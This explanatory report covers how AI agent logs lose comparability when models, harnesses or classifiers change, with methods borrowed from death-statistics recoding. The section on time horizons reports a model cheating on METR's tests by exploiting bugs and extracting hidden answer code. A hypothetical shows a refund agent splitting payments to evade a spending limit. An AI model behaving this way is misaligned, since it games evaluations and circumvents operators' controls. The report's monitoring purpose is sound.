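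The denominator of a rate should therefore be something that neither the model nor the harness can change. Refund requests work fairly well because customers create them. Runs are less suitable, since a new harness may split one long run into two. Even requests depend slightly on the agent. If the new model's refusals are unclear and 100 customers write a second time, the shop has 1,100 requests instead of 1,000, and the same 80 escalations make up 7.3% instead of 8%. Counting orders instead of requests avoids this problem. Tool calls remain the right unit for questions about the calls themselves, such as how many of them fail.

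The number of actions per run (k) can vary widely between models, even on the same tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. On 110 shared tasks in the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per run and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 12.8. If both models asked a person for help in one run out of ten, the rate of requests per action would still rise from 0.41% to 0.78%. On one task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five attempts, but Opus averaged 62.4 actions and Sol 15.0.

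The number of actions an agent takes can rise or fall from one model version to the next. Claude Opus took 47.2 actions in version 4.6, 33.2 in version 4.8 and 47.6 in version 5. Further training of a single model can also change the number. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding model, tool calls per run fell from 52.2 to 38.6.

Changes to a model's settings can also make records less comparable. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks while it works. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at "xhigh". An operator may not notice a change in effort, because providers change the default. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that don't specify the effort run at medium on Opus 5.5 but ran at high on Opus 5.

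*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), another study of coding agents, found that longer runs can be associated with either success or failure, depending on whether the analyst holds the agent or the task difficulty constant. Analysts therefore can't correct for run length by treating longer runs as harder cases.

### New options, parallel calls and sub-agents

The same outcome means something different when the agent's options change. Suppose the shop gives its agent a voucher tool in August, and the agent offers vouchers to 40 customers whose requests it would otherwise have escalated. Escalations fall from 100 to 60. The records are accurate, but the agent chose "escalate" from three options in June and from four in August.

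Some changes of this kind come from switching to a new model. Opus 5.5 no longer supports forced tool use, which let developers require the model to call a tool instead of answering in text. If the shop had used this setting to make the model choose between "pay", "refuse" and "escalate", the new model would have a fourth option, replying to the customer in text. A harness that writes its record when one of the three tools runs would then miss every request that ended in a text reply.

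The option set can also change during a run. A test feature from Anthropic lets developers add a tool in the middle of a conversation, so the harness has to record the options at each decision, not only at the start. If the shop does this, the manager can compare decisions that were made with the same options. For example, if vouchers are available only for orders above 50 euros, the agent's options for smaller orders are still the same as in June.

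Changes in permissions can also make counts of human approvals less comparable. According to Anthropic, the coding agent Claude Code has a command that scans past sessions for common read-only tool calls and proposes a list to allow without asking. After a user accepts the list, the log contains fewer approvals, even if the agent attempts the same actions.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's tools change but its abilities stay roughly the same. Three models worked on the same 65 software issues with six different sets of tools, ten times per combination, for 11,700 runs in total. The models solved similar shares of the issues with each set. But when they wrote Python code instead of calling separate tools, they needed 41.6% fewer steps than with a plain command line. Of 100 Python actions inspected, 97 performed operations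 that the command line also allowed, but the agents had bundled several operations into one step.

Bundling also occurs when a model requests several tool calls in one reply. If the harness writes one record per reply, three lookups produce one record when the model requests them together and three when it requests them in separate replies. Giving every action its own record and linking the records from the same reply fixes this.

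A main agent can start additional agents, called sub-agents, for part of a task, and their decisions can be missing from the log altogether. One tool that Xu and colleagues tested passes a plain-English search question to a sub-agent, which runs a series of search commands, but the main agent's own record contains only a single call. The number of sub-agents also varies between versions. Opus 4.7 starts fewer by default than Opus 4.6 did, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). The following month, Anthropic (2026) added a feature to Claude Code that runs one task across many sub-agents in the background.

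In the shop, three sub-agents might each ask Dana about the same jacket. If their records share the request's identifier, the manager can count requests with at least one escalation, so this request is counted once instead of three times.

### Stated reasons and confidence

A reason field can become empty without any error. Suppose an agent writes short notes between tool calls, such as "The receipt is missing, so I will ask Dana," and the harness copies them into the shop's reason field. In Opus 5.5, Anthropic moved these notes into separate thinking blocks, whose text is empty at the default setting. After an upgrade from Opus 5, the number of escalations that mention a missing receipt could fall from 60 to 0 overnight. The shop can restore the text by changing the setting. It should also record the setting, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether the agent gave no reason or the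 provider withheld it.

An instruction can have a milder effect. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and withdrew the instruction four days later. During those four days, an agent that used to mention both the missing receipt and the customer's tone might have had room for only one of them. If a provider returns a summary of the model's reasoning, any change in how it writes summaries would also alter the field.

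Confidence scores can change in meaning when the model changes. Suppose the agent gives each decision a confidence score between 0 and 1, and staff later check a sample. They agree with 80% of the old model's decisions scored at about 0.8, but with only 65% of the new model's decisions at the same score. A rule that sends every decision below 0.7 to a person would then let more mistakes through, while the average confidence in the log would stay stable or even rise.

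There seem to be no published measurements of how agents' stated confidence shifts from one model version to the next, so this risk is plausible but undocumented. The shop can check for a shift by calculating, for each version, the share of decisions at each confidence level that were correct. Until then, the manager should compare confidence scores only within one version.

### A constant name for a changing system

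The shop may not know it has a new model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its safety policies and the software that runs it without changing the address customers send requests to.

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, which is a real change in behaviour. In a programming test, the researchers sent each answer directly to a website that runs code and checks the result. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks that the website couldn't run. Once the researchers removed such additions, the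 share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The original pass rate depended on formatting as well as code quality, so it fell even though the code had improved.

Chen and colleagues also tested a simple agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer but did not give it in the format the agent software required, so the software returned an error. At least some of the rise may therefore reflect changes in formatting rather than better answers.

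Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusions in long conversations. They tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The result shows that a model can change a great deal while its name stays the same, but the chatbot had no tools, so the study doesn't show how such a change affects an agent's records.

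You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it always refers to the same weights. A name containing "latest" probably doesn't, but "claude-opus-5" does, according to Anthropic, even though it contains no date. The shop therefore has to look up each provider's policy. If a provider doesn't promise a fixed model, the date of each record is the only clue to which weights produced it.

An agent can also change while the model stays the same. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product and found no fault in the service that runs the models. One change was the 25-word instruction. Another lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, which Anthropic reversed on 7 April. The third was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session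 had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, and users saw repetition and odd tool choices. A log that recorded only the model's name would show the same value throughout these weeks. The changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The bug alone took Anthropic more than a week to find.

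According to VibeCodeHQ's blog post *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo had tried to measure the decline by analysing 234,760 logged tool calls from 6,852 sessions, and she blamed updates made in February. The earliest change Anthropic identified came in March. She could detect a change in the agent's behaviour from her records, but finding the cause required Anthropic's release history. The configuration hash matters for this reason, but the shop can compute one only for settings it controls, so for a product like Claude Code it should also record the release number.

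### Telling a shift from chance

Some differences between two periods are random. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reran models on identical prompts and compared the sequences of tool calls. On a scale where 1 means that the model reproduced its own sequence, the scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. An analyst who compared one run of an old model with one run of a new one would therefore find a difference even if the two models behaved the same way. Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this random variation by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the same survey. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

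*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on changes in deployed models and criticises it for never stating how small a change its measurements could detect.

Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents on six measures, such as the number of actions and tests. The agents in each pair used the same harness and solved almost the same share of tasks. In 96.7% of the pairs, at least three measures differed by more than their error margins. When the researchers instead split one agent's runs into two random halves, this happened in 0.78% of cases. Call counts and similar measures therefore usually change when the model does, even if the success rate stays the same.

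For decisions with a few fixed outcomes, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple test. The operator runs both versions on the same requests and calculates the share that receive different outcomes:

Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)]

Here x is a request and g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the outcome that version t chooses. Suppose the shop's old and new models each escalate 80 of 1,000 test requests, but have only 50 of those requests in common. Both escalate 8%, but 60 requests get a different outcome, so the statistic is 6%. The shop should also run the old model twice on the same requests. If 2% of the outcomes differ between those two runs, chance alone probably doesn't explain the 6%. The test can't detect a change within an outcome, such as ruder refusal letters.

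### Records that another AI model labels

Organisations often use an AI model to sort records that staff have no time to read. Suppose one sorts the shop's escalations by cause and labels 30 of June's 100 as "damaged goods". In August the shop switches to a newer model that would have given 45 of those 100 the same label. The log now shows a 50% increase in "damaged goods" escalations, although the agent and the customers haven't changed. The classifier is part of V, but a record that lists only the agent's model doesn't show that the classifier was replaced.

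Replacing the classifier that labels the records can change the labels, even if the old classifier was consistent. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) had several models rate the same parts of conversations four times each, and distinguishes ratings that agree across models from ratings that are stable within each model but systematically different between models. Rerunning the old classifier would therefore not show how a new one will label the same cases. The same risk applies to any index that relies on AI ratings, such as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.

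Using a fixed model name only partly protects comparability. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI evaluator influences an agent that adapts its own behaviour. With the dated model "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as the evaluator, the main measure of this influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which model answered.

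Badertdinov and Golubev avoided the problem by using fixed rules to classify actions. Their program gives the same label to the same command every time, but this doesn't guarantee measurement invariance either. They had six AI models label 500 actions and used the labels that at least five agreed on as a reference. The program's labels matched the reference 82.4% of the time for the main type of action, but only 68.8% of the time for the type of change to a file (creating, editing or deleting). If a new model more often uses commands that the rules misclassify, errors will increase even though the rules are the same.

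The shop should record the classifier's version with every label and keep the labelled text. The shop can then run the new classifier on June's escalations and either replace the old labels or calculate a comparability ratio.

### When a scoring rule decides the result

Even when a rule stays the same, a result can lose its meaning if the agent starts to do something the rule handles badly. One example comes from METR, which tests what AI models can do. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long people take, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

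In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this test to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
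|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of the figures robust, and there are reasonable objections to each rule. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

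METR's standard rule hadn't changed, but it has little effect when a model rarely cheats, and METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Comparing 11.3 hours with an older model's figure therefore means comparing a result that depends heavily on the rule with one that may hardly depend on it. The count also includes only the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

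The shop could face the same difficulty. Suppose the new model learns to get around the 100-euro limit by splitting refunds, for example by refunding a 140-euro jacket in two payments of 70 euros. In July, it does this for 20 requests that the old model would have escalated. The schema has no separate value for split refunds, so the harness records "pay". Escalations fall from 100 to 80, and the manager concludes that the agent now handles more requests properly on its own.

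It would be better to give such cases their own value as soon as someone finds them, and to report the escalation rate with and without them. The manager can then see how much the result depends on the rule. METR's post likewise lets a reader who disagrees with the standard rule use another figure.

### Defining decisions by their effects

Many of these problems arise because the log describes how the agent acted. The shop could instead define decisions by their effects. Any transfer of money to the customer would count as a payment, and any file that existed before the run but is missing afterwards would count as deleted. The shop could then catch the split refund by adding up the payments for each order, since two payments of 70 euros total 140 euros, which is above the limit.

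The strongest evidence for recording effects rather than tool calls is that agents edit files in many ways. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a generic harness and 92.4% in Claude Code. It made most of the rest with other commands. Someone who counted uses of the editing tool would conclude that Opus edits far more in Claude Code, while comparing the files before and after each run would reveal every change in both harnesses. Effects also don't depend on how many calls or sub-agents an agent uses, and outsiders can often confirm them. For example, a payment provider can confirm a refund.

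However, effects reflect the whole system, since the permission check, Dana or the bank can stop a payment that the agent chose. A decision not to act has no effect. An effect may also appear too late, as when an agent schedules a payment for the following month. The shop therefore still needs to record what the agent proposed, with the effect as a second field.

A more fundamental objection is that any list of effects reflects what agents could do when someone wrote it. A future refund agent might negotiate a discount with a supplier's agent, or write a program that approves later refunds. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge that their categories suit software work and that other fields, such as scientific research, would need new ones.

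The usual response is to add an "other" category and watch whether it grows. If the share of requests involving an effect in this category rises from 0.5% in June to 4% in September, staff can read those cases and split the category into new values, which keeps the older records comparable.

The growth shows up only if "other" stays in the total. Badertdinov and Golubev have categories for "other" and "unknown" actions, but exclude the unknown ones when calculating shares. Suppose an agent runs 10 tests among 100 actions, and after an update the program no longer recognises 20 of the other 90. The share of tests rises from 10% to 12.5%, although the agent still runs 10 tests. An analyst who sees only the shares could mistake this for more careful work.

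Monitoring "other" also fails when a new kind of action fits an old category, because "other" doesn't grow. A log of effects could record the model that extracted the hidden source code in METR's test as having read a file. It would record a program that approves later refunds as a new file, and the program's payments as ordinary payments. The shop can find these actions only if staff also read a random sample of the records in familiar categories. The sample should be larger in the weeks after each change of model or harness.

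## How can records from before and after a change be linked?

Suppose July's new harness goes live at the same time as the new model and records every message to staff as an escalation. The manager now has two sets of records made under different rules and needs a way to express one in terms of the other. Statisticians have the same problem whenever they revise a classification. The best documented case is the change in how the United States counts causes of death.

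### Coding the same deaths twice

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of codes for diseases and causes of death. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998, and ICD-10 from 1999. The new revision had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and changed some of the rules for choosing between causes. A doctor may list several conditions on a death certificate, but the main statistics count each death once, under the condition that started the chain of events leading to death. When a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, ICD-10 treats the pneumonia as a consequence of the stroke and counts the death under stroke.

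Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect by double recording, which means recording the same cases under the old and the new rules. They took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. Software did most of the work from stored data. It rejected about 20% of the certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the study appeared. The comparison therefore covered 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause *i*, the researchers calculated a comparability ratio, the count under the new rules divided by the count under the old rules:

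C<sub>i</sub> = D<sub>i, ICD-10</sub> / D<sub>i, ICD-9</sub>

| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Same deaths under ICD-10 | Preliminary ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |

The CDC page *Comparability ratio* gives final ratios of 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia. The Alzheimer's count rose because ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis and put terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, while ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's.

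Ignoring the ratio can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, according to preliminary data, 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144, so the fall was 0.7% when both years are counted under the same rule.

### A ratio for the refund agent

The shop can do the same with its agent. Before retiring the old harness, it logs the same 500 requests with both versions' recording code. The old rule counts 40 escalations, and the new rule counts 50 because it adds 10 cases in which the agent only asked staff a question. The comparability ratio is therefore 50/40 = 1.25.

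Suppose the June log shows 80 escalations per 1,000 requests and the August log shows 110. Under the new rule, June's rate would have been 80 × 1.25 = 100, so the rise is 10%, rather than the 37.5% that the unadjusted figures give. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* tells readers to adjust old figures in the same way. To compare the state's septicemia deaths in 1998 and 1999, readers multiply the 1998 count of 317 by 1.19, which gives 377.

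The two categories in the ratio have to match. One published list for ICD-9 grouped accidents with adverse effects of medical treatment, while the new list had a category for accidents alone. A ratio between those two categories would have reflected both the change in coding rules and the change in lists, so Anderson and colleagues first sorted the ICD-9 codes into the new list's categories.

A ratio also applies only to particular editions of the rules. The preliminary ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527, because coders under ICD-10 could no longer assume that a vehicle accident on a highway involved a motor vehicle. The United States then decided to keep that assumption, and the ratio became 0.9754. The shop should therefore store each ratio with the version numbers of both recorders.

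One ratio may not fit every group of cases. CDC warns against applying its ratios to separate age groups or sexes, because the mix of causes differs between those groups. If the refund agent asks most of its questions about damaged goods, the ratio for those requests will be above 1.25 and the ratio for wrong sizes will be below it.

### How certain is the ratio?

A ratio based on 500 requests is only an estimate. Its uncertainty depends largely on how many cases the two rules treat differently. Let b be the number of cases that only the old rule counts as escalations, and c the number that only the new rule counts. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is then roughly

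SE(C) = C × √((b + c) / (N<sub>old</sub> × N<sub>new</sub>))

where N<sub>old</sub> and N<sub>new</sub> are the two totals. For simple counts like these, the method that Anderson and colleagues used comes down to this formula. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the ratio.

In the shop, b is 0 and c is 10. The standard error is 1.25 × √(10 / (40 × 50)) = 0.088, and the interval runs from 1.08 to 1.42. If the new rule had dropped 10 of the old escalations and added 20 others, the totals and the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.95 to 1.55. The shop has to keep both results for each request because the two totals aren't enough to calculate the interval.

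Two sets of rules can classify individual records differently even when the ratio of their totals is exactly 1. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both revisions, but the published standard error of 0.0022 implies that about 220 deaths left the category and about 220 others entered it.

With an interval of 1.08 to 1.42 for the ratio, June's adjusted rate could be from 86 to 114 per 1,000, which includes August's 110. The monthly rates also vary by chance. Anderson and colleagues describe a test that combines the uncertainty in both rates with the uncertainty in the ratio. If each month had 1,000 requests, the difference of 10 per 1,000 would have a standard error of about 16, so the manager couldn't conclude that the rate had changed. Recording 5,000 requests both ways would narrow the interval for the ratio to about 1.20 to 1.30, but the monthly rates would still vary by chance.

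A ratio may not be worth publishing for rare outcomes. The ICD study generally left out the ratio for a cause of death if either count was below 20 or the comparison covered less than half of the deaths from that cause.

### Separating the model from the recorder

The ratio of 1.25 converts June's records to the new rule. It can't safely convert August's records back to the old rule, because the old model asked one question for every four escalations and the new model may ask more or fewer.

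The ratio for Alzheimer's disease shifted for a similar reason. Both sets of rules stayed the same, but doctors changed what they wrote on death certificates. From 1996 to 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's under ICD-9 rose only from 21,397 to 22,725, while deaths coded as presenile dementia, most of which ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's, rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would be at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998 and perhaps as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999, compared with 1.55 for 1996.

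To find out whether the ratio has shifted, the shop can use a two-by-two design. Each model handles the same 500 test requests, and both recorders log every run. The results might look like this:

| | Escalations, old recorder | Escalations, new recorder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| New model | 30 | 55 | 1.83 |

From ordinary logs, the manager would know only the 40 and the 55. The old recorder's column shows that the new model hands over a quarter fewer requests. The new recorder's column shows that it contacts staff 10% more often, because it asks 25 questions instead of 10. The apparent rise of 37.5% can be split in two ways:

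55/40 = (50/40) × (55/50) = 1.25 × 1.10

55/40 = (55/30) × (30/40) = 1.83 × 0.75

The first factor in each line is the effect of the recorder, and the second is the effect of the model. If both models had a ratio of 1.25, the two lines would be the same and one ratio would be enough. Here they differ, so the manager has to decide which definition matters. Both matter for planning staff hours, since an escalation probably takes more of Dana's time than a question.

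The design works only while the shop can still run the old model, and it assumes the recorder can be separated from the rest of the harness. If the new recorder works only inside the new harness, which also has different tool descriptions, the second column will include behaviour changes caused by the new harness.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) makes similar distinctions for coding agents. It uses separate data for reruns of an unchanged agent, for changes of model or settings, and for changes of framework (roughly, the harness). The reruns show how much results vary by chance. The data on frameworks come from five products running several different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the framework.

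### Replaying a single decision

Replay means giving stored inputs to a new version of the system. For order 5512, the harness would have saved everything the old model received just before it escalated: the customer's message, the order, the refund policy and the list of tools. The shop sends the same material to the new model and records whether it pays, refuses or escalates. Once the shop has done this for all of June's requests, the manager can compare the two models on identical cases.

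This comparison is sound for a single step because the new model can't have influenced anything it receives. Both models get the same customers, amounts and policy, and no money moves. The shop needs the complete input, because a model can't work from a hash. The shop should also rerun the old model to see how often its choices vary on the same input.

The result applies only to situations that the old model reached. The stored input includes the old model's earlier messages and lookups, so the replay won't show whether the new model would have asked for a photo of the jacket before deciding.

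Vispute and Kadam propose a "mock" replay for their Agent Execution Records, which repeats an investigation with a new model or prompt but supplies the tool outputs from the original run. A report then shows whether the agent drew the same conclusion from the evidence at each step and whether it reached the same final verdict. They also describe a "narrate" mode, which only displays the old run, and a "live" mode, which repeats the plan on current systems and may get different answers because those systems have changed. They planned to test mock replay on 50 incidents with a changed prompt but report no results.

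### Why whole runs are harder to replay

Over a whole run, an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions. Suppose the old model looked up the jacket's price, but the new one tries to look up the delivery report. The recording contains no delivery report, and giving the new model the price instead would make the rest of the run meaningless.

One solution is to end a replay with an error as soon as it departs from the recording, as the open-source agent recorder *NovaFabric* does in its mocked mode (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). This prevents false results but leaves an unrepresentative sample of completed replays. If 600 of 1,000 replays reach the end, they are the 600 in which the new model behaved most like the old one, so a comparison based on them would understate the difference between the models.

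Small differences can also add up. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an upper limit for this. Suppose that, in any situation either model could reach, the probabilities they give to any set of actions differ by at most ε, and that L decisions remain. On a scale from 0 to 1, their expected final scores then differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>L</sup>

With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 for one remaining decision and 0.40 for ten. The actual difference may be much smaller, but close agreement at single steps doesn't rule out a large one. The shop would also know ε only for situations that came up in the old model's runs.

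Some direct evidence shows that single steps can mislead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. They gave both versions identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained version chose better actions in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game, but it succeeded more often over whole runs when it had enough turns. Its advantage came mostly from recovering from errors. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained version made the better next move in 67.3% of the programming cases and 65.7% of the game cases.

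At the shop, two models could therefore escalate equally often in a step-by-step replay but at different rates in live use. For example, the new model might retry a failed lookup where the old model escalated.

Statistical correction of the old logs is difficult too. Microsoft could estimate how other selection rules would have performed on its news system because the system recorded the probability of each choice. According to *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models from logged data, these probabilities are often unavailable when users reach a model through a provider's interface. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that estimates taken directly from an old model's runs are severely biased. It describes a simulator trained to generate the new model's runs instead, but the accuracy of those estimates depends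 on how well the simulator imitates the real environment.

A resettable copy of the environment avoids some of these problems. In *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving agents' harnesses, each replay reruns the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the original software project, so the outputs come from the environment instead of the recording. *VERSE* doesn't call a model in these replays. But if the shop had a copy of its order system as it stood on 12 June, the new model could retrieve the delivery report, though customers' later replies would still be missing.

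Replay is currently better supported for testing code than for comparing models. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that takes some steps of a run from the recording and executes the others with new code. In one test case, an agent refunds an amount based on the order number. The recording supplies the model's faulty request, the payment tool runs live, and the test checks whether a new spending cap blocks the refund. Across six such incidents, the tests rejected the faulty code and accepted both the fix and harmless edits.

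Those six incidents were short and used simulated responses instead of a real model, so the results don't show how well the method handles a model whose answers vary. The tool also stops if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but doesn't detect steps that occur in a different order. The shop could still use this kind of replay for double recording by taking all the model's replies from June's recordings and running only the new recorder live. That would give it the old model's count under the new rule without another model call.

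### Recoding old transcripts

If the shop has kept readable transcripts from both periods, it can ignore the original labels and use a fixed classifier to apply one definition of "escalate" to both the June and August transcripts. Similarly, in the ICD study, the 1996 certificates could be coded again because the statistics office still had the data that its coding software had used.

The shop needs a classifier it can keep unchanged, such as a set of rules or an AI model whose weights it stores itself.

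Even a fixed classifier can make more errors with one model than with another. If it finds 95 of the old model's 100 escalations but only 80 of the new model's 100, the recorded count falls by 16% although the true count hasn't changed. Staff should therefore label a random sample of transcripts from each model by hand, without knowing which model produced which transcript. They should also compare the share of each model's transcripts that the classifier couldn't read, since a difference would also distort the result.

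Recoding to fit the newest definition can leave earlier breaks unresolved. CDC recalculated its death rates for 1980 to 1998 with ICD-9 codes that better match the ICD-10 categories. It says this may reduce the break in 1999, but that nobody has measured the effect on the earlier break between ICD-8 and ICD-9.

### Reference tasks

Reference tasks are a constant set of test cases that every version of the agent handles. The shop could keep 100 invented refund requests with fixed orders, messages and policies, and run each one ten times whenever it changes the model or harness. The tasks contain no personal data, so the shop can keep the full transcripts indefinitely.

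Reference tasks are particularly useful after several changes. If the shop links each version to the next with a comparability ratio, the errors accumulate, so four ratios with a standard error of 7% each give a combined error of about 14%. With reference tasks, the shop can compare the fifth version directly with the first. It still needs to apply one recording rule to all the results, which is easy if it has the transcripts.

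Each change requires 1,000 runs in this example. Running only some of the tasks would reduce that number, and *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* studies how to choose them from records of earlier runs. It cautions that a new framework can change an agent's whole approach, so earlier runs may be a poor guide to which tasks matter.

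The main drawback is that invented requests may not resemble real ones. If they include no forged invoices, they can't show that the new model handles them badly. Adding new requests helps, as long as the shop keeps reporting results for the original 100 separately.

### Declaring a break

The shop can also leave the old figures alone and mark a break in the series. Oregon did this with its death statistics. Its tables for years before 1999 keep the original ICD-9 codes, and the state publishes the comparability ratios alongside them. Readers can see where the rules changed and decide whether to adjust the figures.

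When a correction would be unreliable, it is better to mark a break in the records. If the shop has only eight cases of some outcome recorded both ways, a ratio calculated from them would look more precise than it is. A break is also better for the agent's stated reasons and confidence scores, because models may not share a common scale for them. The manager can't compare months across the break but can still compare months on the same side of it.

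### What each method costs and needs

| Method | What the shop must have kept | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double recording | A working copy of the old recorder | Running two recorders for a time | The ratio may not fit a new model |
| Two-by-two design | The old recorder, and access to the old model | Running both models on the same requests | Tests may differ from live use |
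| Replay of one decision | The model's complete input | One or more model calls per decision | Covers only situations the old model reached |
| Replay of a whole run | All inputs and tool outputs, or a resettable environment | Building and maintaining the replay system | New choices may lead outside the recording |
| Recoding | Readable transcripts and the classifier | Classifying them and checking a sample by hand | Errors may differ between models |
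| Reference tasks | The tasks, their environment and earlier transcripts | Repeated runs at every change | Tasks may not resemble real requests |
| Declared break | Version labels and the date of the change | Almost nothing | No comparison across the break |

For the manager's question, recoding is probably the most worthwhile method. It uses real requests, doesn't need the old model, and still works if someone discovers months later that the definition had changed. If the shop already keeps the full model calls for a random sample of requests to search for omissions, it can use them for both recoding and replaying single decisions. Double recording is worth adding whenever the shop plans a new recorder, because it needs no classifier and takes little extra work while both versions are installed.

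If the shop kept no transcripts and has already removed the old recorder, it should declare a break on 1 July. It can then immediately start keeping a random sample of full model calls to link the records when it next replaces the model.

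## What do legally required records fix, in cars and under the EU AI Act?

The shop writes its own schema, but for some machines the law specifies what the record contains. The oldest example here is the event data recorder (EDR), which stores data such as a car's speed and braking around the time of a crash. In the United States, a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule called Part 563 fixes the trigger, the fields and the sampling rates for these recorders. The EU AI Act instead requires logs that serve certain purposes and leaves most of their content to the companies that build the systems.

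### What a crash recorder has to store

Carmakers can choose whether to install an event data recorder, but any recorder they install must follow Part 563. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that complies.

While the car is moving, the recorder holds the latest data in temporary memory and constantly overwrites them. In a crash, it saves them permanently. Under NHTSA's (2011) edition of the rule, the recorder does this when the car's velocity changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or when an air bag deploys, whichever happens first. Ordinary driving can't reach this threshold, because even full braking on a dry road changes a car's speed by only about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds.

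Every recorder must store 15 data elements:

| Data elements | Period | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Change in velocity along the car's length | Up to 250 milliseconds from the start of the crash | 100 |
| Largest change in velocity, and when the car reached it | Up to 300 milliseconds from the start of the crash | One value each |
| Speed, accelerator position, brake on or off | 20 seconds before the crash (5 seconds in older designs) | 10 (2 in older designs) |
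| Driver's seat belt, air bag warning lamp | 1 second before the crash | One value each |
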